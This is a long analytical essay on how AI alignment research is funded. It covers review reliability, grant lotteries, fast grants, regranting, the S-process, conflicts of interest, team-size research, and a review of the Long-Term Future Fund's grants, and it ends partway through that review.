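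In a 2018 study, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues gave 25 real cancer research applications to 43 reviewers in mock NIH panels. The NIH had funded 16 at the first attempt and the other nine after resubmission. Before the panels met, two reviewers of the same application agreed no more closely than reviewers of different applications, and their scores did not distinguish the applications funded at the first attempt from those funded after resubmission.

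All three findings can be true, because scores predict less within a narrow range of quality. If scores and results correlate at 0.30 across all applications, they will correlate at only about 0.15 among the best-scored fifth, and scores will explain 2 per cent of the variation in results instead of 9 per cent. Pier and colleagues' applications also came from a narrow range, since the NIH eventually funded every one.

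Averaging reviewers' scores also helps. If the correlation between two reviewers' scores is only 0.1, the correlation between the average scores of two separate groups is 0.25 for groups of three and about 0.7 for groups of 20. Li and Agha studied more than 130,000 grants, enough to detect a relationship too weak to help anyone choose between two good proposals.

Nicholas Graves and colleagues measured how much luck affects a panel's funding decisions. They repeatedly resampled the panel members' scores for 2,705 proposals submitted to the Australian medical funder in 2009. About 9 per cent of the proposals won funding every time, 61 per cent never did, and 29 per cent won or lost depending on whose scores were counted. A funder with similar results can save effort by identifying the clear cases quickly and not ranking the middle group precisely.

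### Drawing lots among good proposals

In a partial lottery, reviewers decide the clear cases and the funder draws lots among the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used draws for its Explorer Grants, worth NZ$150,000, since 2013. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses a narrower version. Statisticians estimate the uncertainty in each proposal's rank, and only proposals too close to the funding line to separate go into a draw.

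When Mengyao Liu and colleagues surveyed Explorer Grant applicants, 63 per cent of the 126 who replied favoured the lottery and 25 per cent opposed it. Support fell to 40 per cent for other kinds of grant. Past winners were more supportive than unsuccessful applicants. Most respondents said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their applications. They still had to get past reviewers to reach the draw, and a better proposal improved their chances of doing so. A funder that wants to save applicants' time therefore has to ask for less in the application.

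The British Academy began drawing lots for its small research grants in 2022 and has reported a more diverse set of applicants and institutions than in earlier years. Publicity or other changes could explain part of the difference. Published evaluations of lotteries deal mostly with who applies and what applicants think, and much less with the quality of the resulting research.

A draw could provide that evidence, but it would have to be large. With 50 winners and 50 losers, a study would detect a difference of 0.56 standard deviations four times out of five, and would usually miss anything much smaller. No single alignment funder is likely to have 100 applicants of nearly equal merit in one round, so several would have to pool their draws. They would also have to follow up the losers as carefully as the winners.

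### Deciding in two days

The economist Tyler Cowen, the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu set up Fast Grants in April 2020 to fund research on Covid-19. They offered grants of $10,000 to $500,000 and promised decisions within 48 hours. The application took less than half an hour. In the first week, a panel of around 20 reviewers received about 4,000 serious applications. Decisions in later rounds took up to two weeks. By mid-2021 the programme had raised more than $50 million and made over 260 grants.

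In a survey of recipients, 64 per cent said their work would not have happened without the grant, and 32 per cent said the grant had sped it up by a few months. The first figure surprised the founders, who had assumed that scientists at leading universities could find money elsewhere. More than half of the respondents said they spent over a quarter of their time applying for grants.

These answers come from people who had just received money from the organisation asking the questions. Nobody surveyed the rejected applicants, some of whom may have done the same work with other funding. The pandemic also made speed unusually valuable. Fast Grants is good evidence that a small expert panel can distribute tens of millions of dollars quickly, but it does not establish that the panel chose as well as a slower one would have.

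Alignment funders differ widely in how quickly they respond to applicants. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported a median response time of 29 days at the Long-Term Future Fund between January 2022 and April 2023. Kim (2026) reports in *What's wrong with grantmaking?* that evaluations at Coefficient Giving regularly take months. A four-month wait matters little to an organisation with enough money for a year, but an individual who has left a job may have to take another one before the answer comes.

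### The load on alignment grantmakers

Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff investigated and recommended AI safety grants. He called this a low-confidence estimate that took him 20 minutes, and put the number at 70 to 90 if it included programme leaders, advisers and similar roles. He expected the field to direct more than $1 billion in 2026, including money for policy and training as well as alignment research. Divided among 30 to 60 grantmakers, $1 billion is an average of about $17 million to $33 million each for the year.

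That workload depends on the size of the grants. The Long-Term Future Fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants over the period Bergal and colleagues cover, an average of about $37,000, and accepted 37.4 per cent of applications. Hazell spent about a third of his time at Coefficient on other work, such as advising grantees and hiring, which would leave roughly 1,330 hours a year for grants. The table applies that acceptance rate and those hours to three average grant sizes, the largest of which is Open Philanthropy's average AI safety grant.

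| Average grant | Grants per grantmaker per year | Time available per application |
|---|---|---|
| $43,000 | 390–780 | 40–75 minutes |
| $250,000 | 67–133 | 4–7 hours |
| $1.67 million | 10–20 | 25–50 hours |

If the whole sum were split into grants small enough for individuals, grantmakers would have to decide almost entirely on reputation or first impressions, because no one could check references, read earlier work and interview an applicant in 40 minutes. That puts pressure on funders to make large grants to organisations, whether or not organisations do better research.

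Hazell says he regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough get rejected or left waiting because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. The same happens at smaller funders. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reported that a general grants programme funded 42 of 654 applications, and that some good ideas lost out because the evaluators could not examine them deeply enough.

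Caleb Parikh, who headed the Long-Term Future Fund until its managers decided to close it in 2026, doubts that "evaluator hours" are the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, he argues that the field more urgently needs people who notice important, overlooked ideas and act on them. He thinks full-time grantmakers have too little contact with research and with building organisations to develop that kind of judgement, so the fund relied mostly on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it funded.

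Parikh and Hazell disagree less than it first appears. Parikh accepts that dedicated staff are a great help in getting through many small grants, which is where the table shows that grantmakers run short of time. At $1.67 million a grant, there is time to investigate carefully, but it is hard to know what would be worth that much. Hazell wants more grantmakers to look for founders and design programmes rather than mainly sort applications, and he thinks donors would give more if there were more people to vet the opportunities.

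#### Spending the hours where they matter

Evaluators can also spend their time selectively. *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* (corrigibility means an AI system's willingness to let people correct it) divides applications into obvious rejections, obviously promising ones, mediocre ones, and ones that might be either very promising or an attempt to trick the reader. Only the last group gets significant time, and mediocre applications usually get no money, because most of the value comes from a few outstanding successes. This is sensible if the grantmaker can recognise the "obvious" cases, but the expert reviewers in Pier and colleagues' study could not agree on which applications were better.

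An applicant currently has to identify what the field needs, design a project and be the right person to carry it out, and the funder has to judge all of this at once. Kim proposes that specialists instead write detailed plans, which people then apply to carry out. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, already pays $10,000 for each proposal it publishes under one such scheme, and the writers do not have to do the work themselves.

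A funder would then only have to judge whether a given person could carry out a given plan. This approach suits building a dataset or testing software better than open-ended research, where much of a good researcher's value comes from choosing the question. It also turns every grant into a project grant. A commenter on Kim's essay doubts that funders can easily judge whether an applicant could carry out the plan, since referees have little reason to be candid and may never have seen the applicant do similar work.

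### Delegating decisions to regrantors

Under regranting, a funder gives budgets to chosen individuals, who then make grants on their own judgement. No committee has to approve each grant, and a regrantor may already know the applicant's work and so have much less to investigate. By mid-2026, 22 people had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million through Manifund, according to its *Where regrantors give*. The average grant was about $15,000, well below what the Long-Term Future Fund used to give.

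Dozens of the 146 grants in the latest yearly cycle were for $5,000 or less, including $500 for emergency travel to a conference. Spending ten hours on such a request would make no sense for a foundation. But the five largest recipients received $865,000 of the roughly $2 million that regrantors gave in that cycle. Four of the five were established or new organisations, and the other was a film project.

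The regrantor Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research wanted to support individuals studying scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. He gave $25,000, about half of his remaining budget, to Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the forum LessWrong, and noted that this was not what he had meant to fund. Delegation makes small grants easier to give, but regrantors, most of whom have demanding jobs, still need to find enough individuals worth funding.

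Regrantors also face adverse selection. If a project has been looking for money for months, a regrantor may reasonably wonder whether better-informed funders have already turned it down. When Neel Nanda, a regrantor, gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship, he reasoned that other funders had overlooked it. Nominations avoid the problem because the evaluator approaches the candidate. Nanda, for example, asked Forethought, a research group on advanced AI and the cycle's largest recipient, to apply.

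### The S-process and Lightcone Commons

The S-process, which began at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, is an algorithm for combining the judgements of several evaluators and funders. Each evaluator estimates a project's marginal return, the value of the next dollar, at each level of funding. An evaluator might value the first $100,000 for project A at 10 points per dollar, the next $100,000 at 4, and the first $100,000 for project B at 6. With $200,000 to give, the algorithm gives $100,000 to each, even though A is the better project.

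Funders do the same for evaluators, deciding whose recommendations to follow and how far. When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in total. Suppose one has $3 million and would give the project up to $100,000, while the other has $1 million and would give up to $150,000. The larger funder pays $75,000 of the first $100,000. The smaller funder pays the other $25,000 and all of the next $50,000. This discourages funders from waiting for someone else to pay first. A funder could still hide its interest and leave the other to pay the whole $100,000, though the evaluator and blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, thinks this would be obvious to the other participants.

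The process has distributed large sums with very little labour. Twelve evaluators advised on the $34.92 million reported in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). If each had worked the 30 hours that the fund expected in 2026, that would be about $97,000 for each hour of an evaluator's time. Mowshowitz says that he consistently works longer than that, sometimes several times longer, and that the 2026 round was under severe strain. More than 200 applications remained after a first filter, so an evaluator working 30 hours would have less than nine minutes for each.

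Lightcone Commons, a platform that Lightcone Infrastructure launched in 2026, opens the process to any donor giving away at least $100,000 a year. Evaluators no longer have to consider every application and can keep to subjects they know. They can also recommend people who have not applied. A screening team rates applications as they arrive, and the application form has only four required sections. Oliver Habryka, who runs the platform, advises donors to allow about ten hours if they need to decide which evaluators to trust, and 50 hours if they want to choose the grants themselves.

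Evaluators receive 2 per cent of the money that goes through their recommendations, and the platform takes another 3 per cent. The total, $1 million on a $20 million round, is a smaller share than the 9 per cent that evaluation alone cost in the earlier example of a $50,000 grant. But evaluators earn their fee by attracting donors' trust, whether or not their recommendations turn out well. A donor could correct for this only by checking the results of past grants.

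Donors can give selected "direct grantors" a budget to spend immediately, so that applicants don't have to wait for the next quarterly round. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000 and the project also gets funding in the next round, the first $10,000 goes back to the grantor's budget. Grantors can therefore keep making grants if others support their choices, but run out of money if nobody does.

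Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million by late October 2026. Lightcone Commons has since settled the round's grants and published a report on them, though it will take much longer to learn whether the evaluators chose well. At the launch, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz made about $15 million of the $24 million in tentative commitments, and Tallinn's $10 million depended on others matching it. The platform brings in more judges, but so far most of the money comes from the field's existing main donors.

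### Conflicts of interest in a small field

The people best able to judge an alignment proposal have often worked with its author. Habryka was a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund and runs Lightcone Commons, where he is also an evaluator. When the fund decided to distribute much of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons, Lightcone waived its 5 per cent fee to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The fee would have been about $100,000 on the roughly $2 million that the fund planned to contribute.

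A commenter on EA Funds' announcement approved of the waiver but thought fees were the smaller part of the problem. In such a small field, many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The commenter thought this was inevitable, and acceptable if everyone recognises it. Manifund publishes regrantors' reasons, and some mention personal ties. For example, Lauren Mangla gave Lightcone Infrastructure $50,000 and disclosed that her employer was working with it on new projects.

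Excluding everyone with a connection could make decisions worse. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Danielle Li found that NIH reviewers favoured applicants whose work was close to their own, but were also better at telling good proposals from bad in those areas. Their expertise improved decisions slightly more than their bias harmed them. The reviewers in Boudreau and colleagues' experiment were harsher towards work close to their own, but they did not know who had written it. Knowing the applicant may make specialists more generous instead of more critical.

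When a reviewer has a conflict of interest, the NIH can find another biochemist. But if only a few dozen people can judge an ambitious alignment proposal, a strict rule against such conflicts could leave nobody to evaluate it. Astral Codex Ten turned down some good ideas partly because of complicated conflicts of interest. A funder can let the connected expert explain the research and answer questions, while someone with no tie to the applicant makes the decision. If neither can tell which applicants are better, drawing lots has the added advantage that it cannot favour anyone's friends.

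Lightcone Commons relies mainly on openness. Evaluators' rankings are visible by default to all funders and other evaluators. No participant can veto another's grant, which protects unpopular projects from a hostile majority. But a donor who follows a single evaluator lets that evaluator's friendships influence their grants. Applicants from outside the field's social circle are most at risk of being overlooked, because there may be no evaluator who knows them well enough to recommend them.

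## Working alone, in small teams and in large organisations

Applicants whom no evaluator knows often work alone. A funder can pay them directly or support an organisation that might hire them. People who favour paying them directly often cite research on small teams, but that research rarely covers people who live on grants. "Independent" can mean having no employer, no collaborators, or no access to an institution's equipment and colleagues, and a researcher can lack one of these without lacking the others.

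| Researcher | Employer | Collaborators on the work | Institution's equipment and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor writing a paper alone | Yes | No | Yes |
| Two grant holders working together from their homes | No | Yes | No |
| Grant holder working alone in a shared office | No | No | Some colleagues |
| Member of a three-person nonprofit | Yes | Yes | A few colleagues, little equipment |

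Most studies of team size count the authors on a paper, so they measure the number of collaborators. Many of their single authors are probably like the professor in the first row, who has a salary and colleagues who will read a draft. Studies of colleagues and location mostly compare academics with other academics. Only one of the studies below, on inventors, treats people without an organisation as a separate group.

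### Teams and highly cited work

Jones, Wuchty and Uzzi (2008), in *Multi-university research teams*, examined 4.2 million papers and found that collaborations between universities were the fastest-growing kind of authorship. These collaborations produced the highest-impact papers when they included a leading university.

A year earlier, the same three researchers had compared single authors with teams in 19.9 million papers. In science and engineering, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5 over 45 years. Team papers received 1.7 times as many citations as single-author papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many by 2000. Excluding self-citations reduced the advantage by only 5 to 10 per cent.

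Teams gained the most ground among the most cited papers. In the 1950s, a single author in science and engineering was more likely than a team to write one of these papers. By the end of the century, a team's paper was 6.3 times as likely as a single author's to receive at least 1,000 citations. Even in mathematics, the share of papers written by teams rose from 19 to 57 per cent, and those papers received 67 per cent more citations than single-author papers.

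These figures are per paper, but a funder pays for people. Suppose a typical team has four members, each of whom does as much work as a single author. Their paper receives 2.1 times the citations of a single-author paper for four times the labour, or about half as many per person. But it is 6.3 times as likely to reach 1,000 citations, or about 1.6 times as likely per person. On that assumption, funding single authors would produce more total citations, while funding teams would produce more breakthroughs.

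Many co-authors contribute only a few weeks' work, and accounting for this would make teams look better on both counts. But promising projects attract collaborators, and well-equipped laboratories tend to have more people, so some of the teams' advantage does not come from working together.

### Inventors who work alone

Jasjit Singh and Lee Fleming studied more than half a million patents in *Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs* (2010) and found that lone inventors produced more very poor inventions and fewer breakthroughs than teams. They attribute this to collaborators rejecting bad ideas more rigorously and having more knowledge to combine into good ones. Their results don't support accepting a lower average from solitary researchers in the hope that more varied results will include more breakthroughs, as in the earlier example of unusual projects.

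Inventors without an organisation did especially badly. Teams' wider range of technical experience and larger number of outside collaborators explained part of the gap, but not all of it. A wide range of experience did more to prevent failures than to produce breakthroughs.

Selection could explain some of the rest. Companies hire many of the best inventors, and some of those who remain unaffiliated are hobbyists who pay for their own patents. Unlike these hobbyists, a grant recipient has at least persuaded a funder. The study gives good reason to doubt that working alone produces more breakthroughs, but it does not measure how much a capable researcher would lose by leaving a team.

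The disadvantage of working alone also depends on the problem. Chan, Mihm and Sosa's *Revisiting the Role of Collaboration in Creating Breakthrough Inventions* (2021) found that teams had the advantage when an invention could be split into parts for different people to develop. When it could not, lone inventors who had collaborated before could outperform teams.

In alignment, a set of 40 tests for dangerous behaviour is easy to divide among several people, but a new mathematical definition of deception probably isn't. The best candidate for a grant to work alone would then be someone who has spent years working with others and now wants to pursue a problem that is hard to divide. A newcomer who has never worked in a group is a much weaker candidate, whatever the problem.

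### Do small teams disrupt science?

The best-known evidence for small teams relies on a measure called the disruption index. It compares later papers that cite only the new work with later papers that also cite the work it built on. If most later authors cite only the new paper, it has displaced its predecessors. If they cite both, it has developed them. The formula is

D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

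N_F is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references. N_B is the number that cite both the new paper and at least one of its references, and N_R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the new paper. D runs from −1 to 1. If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite it along with a reference, and two cite only a reference, then D is (6 − 2) / 10 = 0.4.

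In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) applied the disruption index to about 42 million articles, as well as to patents and software. Disruption fell by 70 per cent for papers, 30 per cent for patents and 50 per cent for software between teams of one and teams of fifty. Single authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5 per cent by citations, but 72 per cent more likely to write one in the top 5 per cent by disruption. A later version, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, covers more than 65 million papers, patents and software products.

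Some of the difference arises because small and large teams contain different people. When Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same author in teams of different sizes, and adjusted for topic, nearly two thirds of the difference remained. The consistent exceptions were fields such as computing, which includes much alignment research. Researchers in these fields publish mainly at conferences, and the data left out conference papers.

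Wu and colleagues also found that small teams were no more disruptive than large ones among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged money from major government funders. Cautious review panels or the need to follow a funded plan could be responsible. But the data ended in 2014, so these papers had at most six years to collect citations, and the same study found that small teams' work takes longer to gain recognition. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that government funding makes small teams less disruptive.

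#### The dispute over reference lists

Critics of the index point out that a longer reference list can lower a paper's score without any change in its influence. Suppose the paper in the example also cited a famous article. One of the six papers previously counted as citing only the new work also cites the famous article, and so do 30 papers that don't cite the new work. N_F falls to 5, N_B rises to 3 and N_R rises to 32, so D drops from 0.4 to 0.05. Larger teams cite more references on average, so the index may give them lower scores because their lists are longer.

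Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023) describe a related problem in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*. Reference lists have grown longer for decades, which pushes disruption scores towards zero. Their follow-up, *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), compares two article formats in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The journal introduced an online format for longer articles in 2011, and these had 57 references on average, against 41 in the usual format. The longer articles had scores closer to zero, and their extra references accounted for all of the difference.

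Petersen and colleagues analysed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, adjusting for the number of references and citations. Disruption rose slightly with team size, by 0.09 standard deviations from teams of two to teams of 25. They also object that Wu and colleagues mostly ranked papers by percentile. Most scores are very close to zero, so a tiny difference in score can move a paper far up or down the ranking.

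Lin, Li and Wu (2025) reply in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* that Petersen and colleagues counted only the first five years of citations. Among 676,831 papers from 2005, those by larger teams looked more disruptive after five years but less disruptive after 20. This is a strong reply because it compares the same papers at two dates.

In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were as short as those of single authors. When they recalculated the disruption index, it rose with team size whether they counted two years of citations or 30, so a short citation window can't be the whole explanation.

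Huang and Xie also propose a new index, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. The mean score rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index also distinguishes prize-winning papers from ordinary ones much better than the original index does.

Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) argue in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* that the new index has the opposite weakness. Suppose ten later papers cite a new paper, nine of them also cite the famous article it extends, and 40 others cite only the famous article. The original index is (1 − 9) / 50 = −0.16, which correctly marks the paper as a development. If the paper also cites four obscure references that nobody else cites, the original index stays the same, but each obscure reference scores 1, so the new index rises from −0.16 to 0.77. The new index gives a positive score to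 106 of the 107 Nobel Prize-winning papers that the original index classes as developing earlier work.

Lin and colleagues also compared papers with the same number of references. Teams were still more likely than single authors to write papers in the lowest 5 per cent by disruption, those that most strongly develop earlier work. But Lin and colleagues did not test whether small teams also write more of the most disruptive papers when the number of references is the same, which a funder looking for breakthroughs would want to know.

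Missing references also distort disruption scores. A paper with no recorded references automatically gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) criticised an influential finding that science has become less disruptive over time. They looked up 100 papers with no recorded references and found that 93 did have references, which the database had missed. When they removed all papers without recorded references, almost all of the decline disappeared.

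Park, Leahey and Funk, who had reported the decline, replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that it persists without those papers. They also found that a fifth of the critics' matched data was not research, and that the data included books by Dr. Seuss. *Nature* published the critique in 2026 under a milder title. In the new title, according to VUB, the Brussels university where the work began, faulty data "can partially drive" the decline. The journal also published a response from Park and colleagues.

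The same fault could exaggerate the small-team advantage, because older papers more often have missing references and more often have a single author. It cannot explain the results of Petersen and colleagues or of Huang and Xie, who left out papers with very short reference lists.

Given this dispute, the disruption index is not a good reason to pay extra for small teams. Whether small teams appear more or less disruptive depends on how researchers treat reference lists, and by one estimate the effect of team size is tiny. Huang and Xie's result is not a good reason to favour large teams either, since they do not claim that adding authors makes a paper more disruptive.

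In UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, James Evans advised funders to "act like a venture capitalist rather than a big bank" and back many small, largely unconnected efforts. That can be good advice even if small teams are no more disruptive than large ones, because funding many approaches makes sense whenever a funder cannot tell which will work.

Evidence for small teams is also not evidence for working alone. In a team of three, two people can notice when the third is spending a year on unproductive work, while Singh and Fleming's lone inventors had no teammates to do this. A donor persuaded by Wu and colleagues could just as well fund a three-person nonprofit as three people working separately.

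### What colleagues contribute

In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang followed the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. The co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. Because the timing of the deaths had nothing to do with the co-authors' abilities, this is much better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of team sizes.

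The loss depended more on whether the two scientists worked on similar ideas than on whether they worked in the same place. A researcher working from home may therefore get much of the benefit of a good colleague in another city. But everyone in the study had already written a paper with the star, and a newcomer would still have to find a way to do that.

Fabian Waldinger studied German universities after the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists. The professors who remained did not become less productive when their departments lost eminent colleagues, but doctoral students in departments that lost strong mathematicians had worse careers. Beginners seem to need good researchers nearby much more than established researchers do.

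Eminent colleagues can also hold a field back. In a later study, Azoulay and two co-authors found that after a star's death, scientists who had never worked with the star published more in the star's field. Their papers drew on different earlier work and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Alignment is small enough that a few people could have similar influence, so funders have some reason to support researchers outside their circle, even if those researchers miss the benefits of belonging to it.

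#### Why productive universities are productive

Professors at prestigious universities publish more than others, perhaps because those universities hire better researchers or because they are better places to work. Samuel Way and colleagues (2019) compared 2,453 early-career computer scientists at 205 North American departments. They matched people who had trained at similar universities but took jobs of different prestige, and people with similar jobs who had trained at different places. The prestige of the current workplace predicted how much someone published, but the prestige of the training did not. Hiring committees may have spotted promise that the matching did not account for, but the result suggests that the workplace matters.

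Sam Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied 78,802 professors at 262 American universities. Prestigious universities had more funded doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, so their professors led larger groups and published more papers. The difference in output appeared mainly in fields where groups publish together. When professors published without members of their group, those at prestigious universities were not much more productive than others. Junior researchers at prestigious universities were also not much more productive than those elsewhere.

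Extra labour therefore explains most of the advantage that elite universities have in the number of papers, although the study does not measure the papers' quality. This weakens the case for sending alignment money to a famous university because its environment is thought to make researchers more productive. A donor may get much the same increase in output by paying for two research assistants at a less famous university or in a small organisation, but a stipend for one person does not cover assistants.

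### Shared offices, mentors and AI agents

A funder can provide some of what a lone researcher lacks, such as nearby colleagues, without setting up an organisation to employ them. Christian Catalini studied a Paris campus where asbestos removal forced laboratories to move, so chance partly determined which ones became neighbours. Laboratories that shared a location were 3.5 times as likely to work together, and those that later moved apart did not collaborate less. If independent researchers behave similarly, a few months in a shared office could start collaborations that continue after they leave.

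Meetings can encourage some of this collaboration for less money. In an experiment at Harvard Medical School, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned scientists to 90-minute sessions where they described their research interests. Two scientists who attended the same session were 75 per cent more likely to apply for a grant together. Both studies measured collaboration, which does not guarantee better research, and their participants already had academic posts.

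If a desk in a shared office costs $800 a month, it adds about 10 per cent to the cost of a $100,000 stipend and has to raise the researcher's output by about as much to pay for itself. That is more than the output the average co-author lost when a star scientist died. An experienced researcher with good contacts may not gain that much, but a newcomer easily could, especially if someone there reads their plans and can tell them what others have already tried. Inviting two people to apply for stipends together costs the funder nothing extra and gives each of them a collaborator.

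AI can replace some of a partner's contribution. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), randomly assigned 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to work on a product idea alone or in pairs, with or without an AI system. The table shows how much better each group's average solution was than that of people working alone without AI.

| Arrangement | Gain in quality (standard deviations) |
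|---|---|
| Pair without AI | 0.24 |
| One person with AI | 0.37 |
| Pair with AI | 0.39 |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it, and adding a partner hardly raised the average further. AI also helped technical and commercial staff produce ideas that drew on both kinds of expertise, which is one of the advantages Singh and Fleming found in teams. But pairs with AI were the most likely to produce solutions in the top 10 per cent, so a funder who wants breakthroughs would still have a reason to prefer pairs.

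The task took about a day, much less than a research project, and the participants used AI systems from 2024. Today's agents can write code and run experiments for hours, so they also do some of the junior labour that Zhang and colleagues found so important. This should make a lone researcher much more productive, but it may not narrow the gap with the labs, whose staff use similar agents with far larger budgets.

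AI may also lead people working separately towards the same questions. Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 41 million papers in the natural sciences and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but that research using AI covered about a 5 per cent narrower range of topics. The difference in output partly reflects which scientists take up AI, and most of the papers used earlier machine-learning methods rather than agents.

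If the second result also holds for agents, a hundred independent researchers who ask similar models what to work on will choose their projects less independently than their separate status suggests. A funder who supports many individuals to get variety should check that their projects differ.

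## The record of grants to independent alignment researchers

Much of the experience of funding independent alignment researchers comes from the Long-Term Future Fund. EA Funds, which ran it, reports that the fund made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million between 2017 and its closure in August 2026, an average of about $43,000 each. These figures include some grants to organisations and some for work on pandemics, forecasting or public education.

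### How such a grant works

Applicants fill in a form describing the work, its length and its cost. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) lists a typical grant of $60,000 to Adam Shimi for a year of independent alignment research, to help with a move from theoretical computer science. Many other grants lasted six months or less.

In a public Q&A, the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) said that its managers each scored an application from −5 to +5, where 0 meant no impact, and that the fund decided by the average. The fund could therefore approve a grant that most managers would not have chosen, if one was enthusiastic and none strongly opposed it.

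The managers commonly offered newcomers about 70 per cent of their expected industry pay. Someone who could earn $200,000 would get $140,000, but would have to pay for things that an employer normally covers. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, thought self-employed people needed 20 to 40 per cent more pay to make up for this. By that estimate, a $140,000 grant is worth roughly the same as a salary of $100,000 to $117,000.

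Grantees are not employees. Americans who count as self-employed buy their own health insurance and pay self-employment tax, which roughly equals the combined payroll taxes of an employer and employee. Some researchers instead join a "virtual institute" such as the Ronin Institute, which can administer academic grants and usually takes a smaller cut than a university. Such institutes can also formally employ researchers, which helps those who need healthcare coverage or welfare benefits. One researcher who compared the two arrangements for their own project found that working without an institute cost less but involved more paperwork.

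Nobody supervises the work unless the grantee finds an adviser. The fund required a progress report on how grantees had spent the money, but its managers evaluated the work in detail only when a grantee applied for a renewal. Most managers had other jobs and worked on the fund for three to ten hours a week.

The fund was willing to renew a grant if the researcher had made strong progress and working alone still seemed the best option. But it did not expect to renew most grants, because many paid for a career change or a single project. It also set a higher bar for renewals, since it was happy to take a risk on an unproven person but not to fund them again after a clear failure. The fund therefore tolerated risk when it chose people, but could not promise them the tolerance of early failure that Manso's model calls for.

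### From organisations to individuals

The fund's first two rounds went mostly to established organisations, according to Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. A new team that included Habryka took over in 2018 and made more grants, many of them speculative. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) reports that the managers gave $875,150 to 21 recipients. They had reopened applications after an unexpected donation of about $715,000. Some readers harshly criticised the choices. By November 2020, individuals received all but one of the grants in a round.

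Habryka explained the fund's focus on individuals mainly by pointing to gaps left by other funders. Open Philanthropy very rarely made grants smaller than about $300,000, and many donors avoided giving to individuals because they could not deduct the gift from their taxes. The fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism, had a system that made such gifts deductible. Habryka said that without Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, much more of the fund's money would have gone to established organisations. The focus on individuals is therefore poor evidence that the fund's managers thought individuals did better research.

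They also found individuals easier to judge. Habryka thought the fund's evaluations worked well for small projects but were not thorough enough to justify giving an organisation $500,000 or $1 million every year.

The fund made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023. Bergal and colleagues cover 327 grants from January 2022 to April 2023, about 40 per cent of all the grants the fund ever made. The share that went to individuals over the fund's whole life is uncertain because a list of grants it shared in 2020 did not sort recipients by type, and 52 grantees in the later period, who received $1.41 million, asked for their grants not to be reported publicly.

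### Why the managers closed the fund

Caleb Parikh gives several reasons for the closure in EA Funds' announcement. He and the other managers had other work that they thought would do more good. Applicants also had more alternatives, since several funders had begun making large numbers of grants for technical research and career changes.

Another reason was the legal difficulty of making grants. A charity can give money to another charity fairly easily, but the rules make it harder to pay a private person. Parikh says most of the fund's grants caused no trouble for its host. But many of the grants that excited him most were legally complex or put the host's reputation at risk. These included grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to politics. They took a disproportionate amount of time, and he found himself limiting which grants he would consider.

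Like evaluation, legal work takes a larger share of a small grant than of a large one, but it need not rule out funding individuals. Parikh describes the problem as a trade-off he no longer wanted to make, and the fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, will also pay individuals. In 2020, when an application would have been awkward for their host to fund, the managers sometimes passed it to a private donor.

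*The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*, a notice from EA Funds, directs applicants to the fund's successor. The managers kept control of about $2.8 million, three quarters of the remaining money, for existing applicants and similar projects. They retired the name because, in Parikh's view, the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. If he is right, the fund's results are weak evidence of how well another team would do making similar grants.

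### What became of the grants

Sempere's review is the most systematic public attempt to find out what the grants achieved. It covers two rounds, from November 2018 and April 2019, so the grantees had at least two years to produce something before the review. Sempere searched briefly for each grantee on Google and two forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and judged whether the grant had met expectations. Sempere left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

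| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

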